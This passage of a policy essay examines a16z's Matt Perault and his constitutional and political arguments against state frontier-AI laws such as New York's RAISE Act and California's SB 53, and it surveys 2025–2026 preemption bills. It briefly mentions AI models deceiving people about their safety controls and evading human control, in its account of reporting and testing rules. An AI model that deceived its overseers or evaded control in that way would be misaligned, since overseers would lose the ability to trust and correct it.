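Barrett's reasoning is a bigger problem for anyone challenging an AI safety law. Perault and Ramaswamy count her among three justices who would have abolished Pike balancing. SCOTUSblog confirms that the other six thought courts could still hear such claims, but Barrett didn't go as far as abolition. She would apply the test where a law's burdens and benefits can be compared. The supposed benefit of a frontier AI law is a smaller chance of mass deaths, and the burden is staff time and slower releases. Gorsuch likened such comparisons to asking whether a line is longer than a rock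 is heavy. On the votes in *Ross*, a challenger who won over all four dissenters would still need a fifth vote, either from Barrett, if she found that the two sides could be compared, or from Sotomayor or Kagan, if one of them found a substantial burden.

### Why AI companies may have fewer ways out

Pork farmers could change all their operations to meet California's rules, set aside some pigs for that market, or stop selling there. They could also pass on some of the cost. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers, especially small ones, often have none of these choices.

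Leaving a state is hardest for open-source developers because anyone can download their models. A developer can forbid use in New York, but users can ignore the prohibition. Perault and Ramaswamy warn that a few strict states could therefore push developers nationwide toward closed models. Allon Kedem, another lawyer on Perault's panel, agreed that open-source developers may be unable to separate one state's users from another's, but noted that a company running its model through a website may be able to block visitors by location. The argument is therefore much stronger for downloadable models than for ordinary chatbots.

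They also say that companies cannot pass on costs when their products are free, because "there is simply no price to raise". They admit that a judge might treat giving a product away as a chosen business method, which the Constitution does not protect. They answer that New York could then end free access for every American. This argument about free products is their weakest, since the leading developers also sell subscriptions and business services, whose prices they can raise.

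Finally, they argue that a developer cannot confine its safety disclosures to one state. A statement covering only the risks in New York would probably violate New York's law, because the law concerns the whole model. They are right, but a company can publish the same document for all 50 states, and it faces a serious conflict only if states impose incompatible requirements.

Ramaswamy's point about training is better. Training takes months and enormous computing power, so no company can train one model for Kentucky and another for California. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, makes the same argument in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, but concedes that the law on extraterritoriality is unsettled. If two states required incompatible training methods, a developer could obey only one of them and would have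 a strong claim. In a post titled *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”*, Farlow, a law student, sees a "credible risk" that a patchwork of state rules would fail Pike balancing. But California and New York now have similar laws, which mainly require companies to publish and report information.

The emphasis on Little Tech is also a difficulty because Pike balancing protects commerce between states, not small companies against large ones. In *Ross*, Gorsuch cited an earlier case about Exxon in which a Maryland law merely shifted business from one group of out-of-state suppliers to another. If a New York law moved customers from a startup in Seattle to Google, that would hurt Little Tech but might not count as a burden on interstate commerce.

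### The laws in New York, California and Colorado

Perault and Ramaswamy applied their argument to New York's RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it. The bill covered models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A Texas developer with no New York customers could therefore be liable if another company built a New York service on its model. They also feared that a court could stop a developer in Washington State from releasing an open model if someone's use of it in New York created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

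Yet they wrote in the same article that nothing in the bill strengthened protection against unsafe AI and that it only added costly procedures. These objections conflict, because a law that can keep a dangerous model off the market does protect against unsafe AI. They could still argue that this protection wasn't worth its cost, but they would have to count it as a benefit.

Mezzina explained to Perault why the wording of such a law matters. California may ban the sale of pork from mistreated pigs, but a California law that made it illegal to mistreat pigs in Iowa whenever the meat later reached California would raise a serious constitutional question. The New York bill had elements of both approaches, since deployment in the state triggered duties about work done elsewhere. A third panelist, William Jay, objected to provisions that bar a company from marketing a model anywhere until it has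 filed papers with one state, although he thought the filing itself might be a small burden. Kedem thought courts might avoid the problem by reading a broadly worded law as covering only activity within the state.

The Act that became law in New York is milder and close to California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two laws with a federal proposal. Both laws require large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft and govern their use inside the company. Frontier developers must also publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. Fines reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.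 The comparison doesn't mention the power to block releases that Perault and Ramaswamy feared, so New York now has a lighter burden to defend.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and includes plans for a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. Senator Scott Wiener's office says in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that companies must report dangerous deception by a model, such as giving false information about how well its safety controls are working in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The office also says the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI.

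The September 2025 article does not mention SB 53. Perault discussed it on the later panel, where he called it "a set of disclosure requirements for model developers" and noted that it is not limited to development or deployment in California. He asked the lawyers what concerns it raised and did not call it unconstitutional. In *Who Regulates AI?*, he said that several California bills were "wide open" on this point.

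Supporters of the two laws can answer that the heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish release reports and report incidents, but few startups train on that scale. SB 53 also burdens other states less than the pork law did, because several of the biggest developers are in California.

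Perault and Ramaswamy gave two more examples, California's proposed AB 1018 and Colorado's SB 205. AB 1018 would have required developers to test for unequal effects on different groups, pay for outside audits, disclose details to customers and put an employee in charge of compliance. They complained that a company in Washington State could be liable without doing business in California. They also cited an official estimate that the bill might cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that estimate was for California's local government agencies, so it is weak evidence of the burden on interstate commerce. SB 205 imposed similar procedures to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" and also lacked an explicit limit to conduct or sales in the state.

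### Replies from Wiener and legal scholars

Wiener, who wrote SB 53, answered the constitutional argument on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener 2025). He accepted that the law has national effects, but said that a company doing business in California has to follow the state's rules for protecting its residents. Asked whether the Commerce Clause might limit states even when Congress has not acted, he replied "maybe". His argument works for a company with California customers, but it does not settle the case of an open-source developer whose model someone else brings into the state.

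He has also called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Perault and Ramaswamy are right that inaction by Congress does not expand a state's powers, but states already have broad authority to protect their residents. The question is whether these laws exceed that authority.

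Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and one of the podcast's hosts, doubted that the dormant Commerce Clause prevents laws like SB 53. But he thought Congress was the better place to decide how companies build frontier models, because the results affect Minnesotans as much as Californians. It is therefore possible to accept much of Perault's policy without accepting his reading of the Constitution.

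Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* argues that courts have become less sympathetic to claims that online businesses cannot adapt to state law. In *Pataki*, a court struck down a New York law on adult content because websites then had no practical way to tell where their visitors were. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. The essay concludes that companies can now adjust their services by state, and that differences among state laws are not unconstitutional in themselves. However, *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, and tools that locate a visitor do not help a developer who has already released a downloadable model.

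Perault and Ramaswamy also count compelled speech as part of the burden, citing appeals court decisions against disclosure laws for social media. But in a later case, in August 2026, Judge John Cronan dismissed a challenge by the social media company X to a New York law requiring platforms to disclose how they monitor hate speech and disinformation. Stempel reported in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech law* (2026) that Cronan found the law required "purely factual and uncontroversial information". The ruling helps New York and California most where they ask companies to describe their existing policies, because a forecast of catastrophic risk may be more open to dispute.

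### The evidence that judges lack

Ramaswamy and Perault's constitutional argument depends on *Pike* balancing, so the shortage of data they described in *The Evidence Gap*, in April 2026, is a problem for it. They noted that the *Pike* decision offered no method for measuring burdens or benefits, and asked whether a cost of $2 for every $1 of benefit is "clearly excessive" or whether it must be $3 or $4. They warned that judges could uphold bad laws and strike down good ones. Seven months earlier, they had been fairly confident that the New York and California bills would bring few safety benefits.

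They want states to estimate each AI law's costs and benefits before passing it, list less burdensome alternatives, and review the results every six to twelve months. The White House office that reviews federal regulations would analyze state laws that the U.S. attorney general or commerce secretary thought excessive. State attorneys general would document the benefits of their own laws and the costs of other states' laws, and judges would be trained in cost-benefit analysis. They also propose limited trials of new rules, an idea Perault had promoted at UNC.

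Most of this would improve legislation whether or not anyone sued. But the federal analyses would come from an administration that is challenging state AI laws, so judges would have reason to treat them with caution. Better data would not fully answer Gorsuch and Barrett either. Ramaswamy and Perault reply that federal officials have put values on health and safety for decades, but those officials work for an elected president, and Gorsuch objected that such choices belong to voters and their representatives rather than to judges. Until the data exist, the states have the advantage, because a challenger has to show a substantial burden before a court will weigh it against a law's benefits.

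### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

In an early test of the argument, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, over SB 205 on April 9, 2026. The suit rested partly on the dormant Commerce Clause, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The federal government joined on xAI's side later that month. SB 205 was the only state AI law named in President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

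The Justice Department made a different argument from Perault's. It said that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. That argument could succeed against a discrimination law like SB 205, but it would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

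Cole reported in *Trump’s DOJ joins xAI suit against Colorado AI law* that Weiser agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and that the court let the Justice Department join and suspended the deadlines in the case. The parties expected legislators to change the law before it took effect on June 30. A magistrate judge then protected companies from penalties for violations up to 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*.

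Colorado repealed SB 205 on May 14 and replaced it with SB 26-189, which companies must follow from January 1, 2027, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) explains. No judge had ruled on xAI's Commerce Clause claim before the repeal, and none appears to have ruled since. The lawsuit may have helped push legislators to replace the law, but Colorado's governor had wanted major changes since he signed it, and the legislature had already delayed it once.

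## The case for one federal law

Congress could settle by statute much of what Perault and Ramaswamy want judges to decide, because federal law overrides conflicting state law (a principle called preemption). Perault argued for a national law seven months before he and Ramaswamy published their constitutional argument. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just alarmed Washington with a capable and apparently cheap model, and Perault opened *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025) by asking which level of government should respond.

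Perault argued that Congress should write any laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models and decide who is liable for AI content and intellectual property infringement. The Federal Trade Commission would lead enforcement. States would apply their criminal, consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust laws to people who misuse AI, and would keep control of matters such as insurance and business registration. They could also run "sandboxes", or short trials under relaxed rules, like those he had proposed at UNC.

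That gives Congress considerable power over model development. Two days later, Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025) summarized Perault as wanting regulators to stay far away from model development. The two positions are compatible if Congress has the power but rarely uses it, but nothing in his division of labor requires Congress to hold back.

Perault's main argument for a national law is that differing state rules are a burden, especially for startups. He asked readers to imagine a messaging app that worked one way in Florida and another in California. By spring 2026, he counted roughly 1,500 AI bills in that year's state sessions. On a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, he said that a16z had warned one of its companies about a state bill that the company had not been following and that would have essentially put it out of business.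 He did not name the company or the bill.

The messaging app is an odd example, because Perault's proposal would leave much of that problem in place. States would keep their power over consumer protection, so a startup selling a chatbot could still face 50 sets of rules about what it tells customers. The Oregon and Washington chatbot laws he mentioned on the podcast could also survive, to the extent that they protect users. His division of power between states and the federal government helps companies that train models much more than companies that build products on them, and most startups build products.

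DeepSeek is also weak evidence against state laws. California's law on frontier models took effect a year after DeepSeek's release, so it cannot have slowed the American companies that DeepSeek surprised. Perault was concerned that compliance might take money and staff away from research in the future.

### The moratorium of 2025

Perault's February post also raised the idea of a moratorium, a period in which states could not regulate AI. A bipartisan House task force had discussed one. He wrote that a moratorium could establish a national approach while the technology was young and still leave room for state regulation later. He presented it as an option and did not say how long it should last.

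In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI for ten years. The Senate's version made this moratorium a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money. A proposal to shorten it to five years failed, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Collin McCune of a16z said on the firm's podcast that September that one or two Republican defections were enough to sink the moratorium, because Republicans were passing the bill without Democratic votes. He also blamed AI safety groups for lobbying against it and its supporters for being badly organized, and said people had misread it as a ban on all state law. McCune later said that it "almost got done". The final vote seems to contradict him, but it probably exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's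 main advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once the compromise had failed.

Perault commented most fully on the moratorium in 2026. He said the firm should "own" having lost the argument, and that the word "moratorium" had put people off. He pointed out that the proposal had exempted generally applicable laws, such as a fraud statute that applies whether or not the swindler uses AI. But he said his own view was "not exactly in line with the moratorium", because he would let a state pass a fraud law that applied only to AI.

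Perault distinguishes laws about using AI from laws about developing it, while the moratorium distinguished general laws from laws specific to AI. The moratorium might have blocked a state from raising penalties for cloning a relative's voice, but his proposal would allow it. He did not draw this contrast in February 2025, when he described the moratorium simply as a pause in state regulation.

### The firm's nine-part plan

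On December 17, 2025, a16z published *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* under the firm's name rather than Perault's. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* reported that the plan was released on the Wednesday after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The first of the plan's nine parts calls for punishing harmful uses of AI, the policy Perault had advocated all year. Four others concern training workers, building infrastructure, funding research and using AI in government. The remaining four cover children, national security, transparency and the powers of the states.

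Under the proposals on children, AI services would have to exclude those under 13 unless a parent consented. When a provider knew that a user was between 13 and 17, it would have to offer parents privacy settings, time limits and basic information about how their child used the product. It would also have to tell the child that the chatbot was not a human or a licensed professional. Providers would need procedures for refusing to help users hurt themselves and for referring them to suicide prevention services. The firm opposed barring all minors from AI, and Perault said on the podcast that a ban makes sense only when the overwhelming majority of uses are harmful.

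For national security, a16z suggested that a federal technical office test whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and whether they could evade human control. These risks go beyond Perault's usual examples of fraud and discrimination. But the plan does not require companies to hand over their models, and it does not let the office delay a release, so a company could presumably decline to take part.

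In the same part of the plan, the firm wrote that AI could let many more people launch cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but concluded that AI creates no additional risk because defenders get better tools too. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a hospital with old software and no security staff may be much worse off even if a bank's defenses improve as fast as the attackers' tools.

The transparency proposal would turn "AI model facts" into a national requirement. The developer of a base model, meaning a general model on which others build products, would have to disclose:

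- who built the model and when they released it
- what period its training data cover
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles
- which languages it supports
- its license or terms of service

Developers would not have to reveal trade secrets or publish the results of safety tests. The firm would exempt "less powerful" models but did not say how to measure power, which raises the same threshold problem that Perault and Appenzeller struggled with.

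The plan would give Congress the lead on regulating model development and protect state authority over AI use through safe harbors, clauses listing the state laws that federal law leaves alone. These would cover consumer protection, civil rights, children's safety, mental health and tort claims, the lawsuits in which injured people seek damages. The exception for tort claims could be very large, because a state could use its courts to influence model development even if its legislature may not regulate it. If a jury in Georgia decides that a company trained its model negligently, the company has a strong reason to train the next one differently for everyone.

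The model facts requirement is a rule about models, since a developer would have to publish the facts even if nobody misused its product. The procedures for children would also apply before any child came to harm. Taken literally, "regulate use, not development" rules out the first requirement and is hard to reconcile with the second. Perault could answer that he always gave Congress authority over development, and that a short fact sheet costs a startup very little. His position would then be more modest than the slogan, since it would allow duties on developers before anyone is hurt, provided that the duties are cheap and national. That is easier to defend, but to reject a proposed safety rule he would have to show that it costs too much for what it achieves, not just that it concerns development.

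### Testing a chatbot before release

Suppose Ohio required companies to test how any chatbot offered to teenagers responds in conversations about suicide, and to keep it off the market until it reliably refused to describe methods.

Suppose a startup sells a homework tutor that runs on another company's model, and the tutor must pass a test meant to protect children. To the startup, this requirement looks like a rule about use, because it applies to a product with a known purpose. It also protects children, which a16z would leave to the states. If the tutor failed the test, the startup might add a filter and try again.

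The same law could reach further when a company trains its own model and offers it directly to the public. If filters miss too many dangerous answers, the company may have to retrain the model. It is unlikely to keep a separate one for Ohio, so the law would change what users in every other state receive. A law that regulates a product in the first case would, with identical wording, shape a national model in this one. Congress could let states set standards for what a chatbot does but forbid them to prescribe how engineers train it. That would be clearer than the slogan, but a strict standard could still force retraining.

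The firm's plan has the same difficulty. It would require procedures for handling suicidal users, and a company can hardly know whether these work without testing them.

Perault's comments on the podcast suggest that he would object to the Ohio law for a different reason. He discussed a rule that would bar frontier developers from releasing a model until it reached a certain score on a government test. "We hear that as licensing," he said, though he acknowledged that many people would not call it that. He trusted the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to produce a workable test at first, but he thought a few large companies would shape it to suit themselves over time. He preferred a choice of affordable tests, with published results that customers could compare.

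Perault is asking whether the government can stop a release and whether a small company can afford the test. These are better questions than whether a law concerns use or development, and they can distinguish between two laws that both regulate development. But publishing test results protects only people who can act on them, so it would do little for the victim of an attack planned with somebody else's model.

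Perault also objected to voluntary certification that protects companies from lawsuits if they pass, because startups might find it harder to pass and would then compete at a disadvantage. Yet the temporary trials he and Brennen proposed in 2024 also offered legal protection to companies that accepted an audit, and would have favored those with the staff to get through it.

The precedents that Perault and McCune chose for a national system support national rules, but they also include the advance permission that a16z opposes. Perault cited the federal telecommunications law of the 1930s, which created an agency that licenses radio stations. McCune compared AI with financial services, where federal and state authorities share oversight and a bank needs a charter before it can take deposits.

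### The executive order and the White House framework

Trump called for one federal standard in November 2025 (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), before the firm published its plan. Some in Congress hoped to revive the moratorium through the annual defense bill. Opponents objected in a November 26 letter published by the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), and Trump then acted without Congress.

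An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order of December 11 directed the attorney general to form a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that kept such laws. The order named interference with interstate commerce as one possible ground for a lawsuit, an argument that Perault and Ramaswamy had published three months earlier. It also directed officials to draft recommendations for Congress.

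State politicians from both parties objected. The Daily Upside reported that nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter, written by a South Carolina Republican, against efforts to curtail state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said he would go ahead with his own protections. Perault has argued that Democrats who like national standards set by California would dislike them coming from Texas or Florida. He is right that the principle has to work for both parties, but the letter suggests that many Republicans would also accept a patchwork of state laws to keep their own powers.

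Under the recommendations, released in March 2026, Congress would preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", as quoted in Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*. Perault welcomed them on the podcast. He read the preemption section as aimed more at development than at harmful use, and approved of its exceptions for states' police powers and zoning. He also liked the attention to fraud and noted that the recommendations included few proposals about development.

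McCune told Perault that Democrats wanted a safety framework like California's SB 53. Perault replied that a16z would "strongly oppose" such rules. He suggested winning Democratic votes by enforcing civil rights law against people who misuse AI and giving the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission more resources. McCune thought Congress might pass something by the end of the year or take two more years.

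### The Great American AI Act

The first serious compromise included the kind of rule Perault had said the firm would oppose. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, frontier developers would have had to publish safety information, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and deal with independent organizations that verify their safety practices (Future of Privacy Forum).

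The draft could have displaced the three existing state laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would also have made CAISI permanent, which Perault and McCune had both viewed favorably. Perault does not appear to have commented publicly on the draft. The draft included the division of power he had asked for since 2025, along with disclosure and auditing duties that he thinks favor large companies.

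The most practical criticism concerned timing. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that the draft relied on testing methods and qualified assessors that did not yet exist. Preemption can begin the day a law takes effect, but building an audit system takes years, so states would have lost their laws before the federal safeguards were ready. With a three-year ban, the gap could last for most of that time. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal rules were working, and Perault's argument for a single standard gives him no obvious reason to object.

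Charlie Bullock went further in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* similarly objects that a weak national standard works like a moratorium if it stops states from passing stronger ones. The same objection could be made to a16z's own plan. If Congress adopted it and displaced SB 53, California would stop receiving reports of critical safety incidents, while the public would gain information about which languages a model supports.

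These objections rest on the argument that states legislate because Congress does not. Marketplace reports that Congress considered 158 bills mentioning AI over two years and passed no comprehensive law. Perault's constitutional reply addresses who has the power to legislate, but not what a California legislator should do about a risk that Perault assigns to Congress when Congress does not act.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of consultation and introduced the resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It set different duties for developers of different sizes and created a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. One sponsor promised that the bill would reach only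 a handful of companies. Perault had told Labenz that this was the reassurance he feared most. Public Knowledge, which had opposed Perault's plan for chatbot immunity in 2023, supported the bill, according to Capitol Releases.

The Fortune opinion piece *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) urged lawmakers not to let the dispute over preemption block the whole effort. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor.

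### Three bills that leave state laws in place

By December 4, 2026, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

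Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which counts as licensing even under a narrow definition. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used internally or released. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that affect third parties. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

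Perault does not appear to have responded publicly to any of the three proposals. His earlier statements suggest he would oppose MONITOR and SAFE, and probably the FRONTIER Act. In 2025 he asked Congress to take charge of regulating model development so that startups would face one light set of rules. Under these bills, startups could need federal approval and also face stricter state laws. The SAFE draft would, however, cover the unreleased models that rules on use miss.

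None of the bills is close to becoming law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation, as Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. On December 2, a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still arguing about preemption on a panel that Keith (2026) covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.
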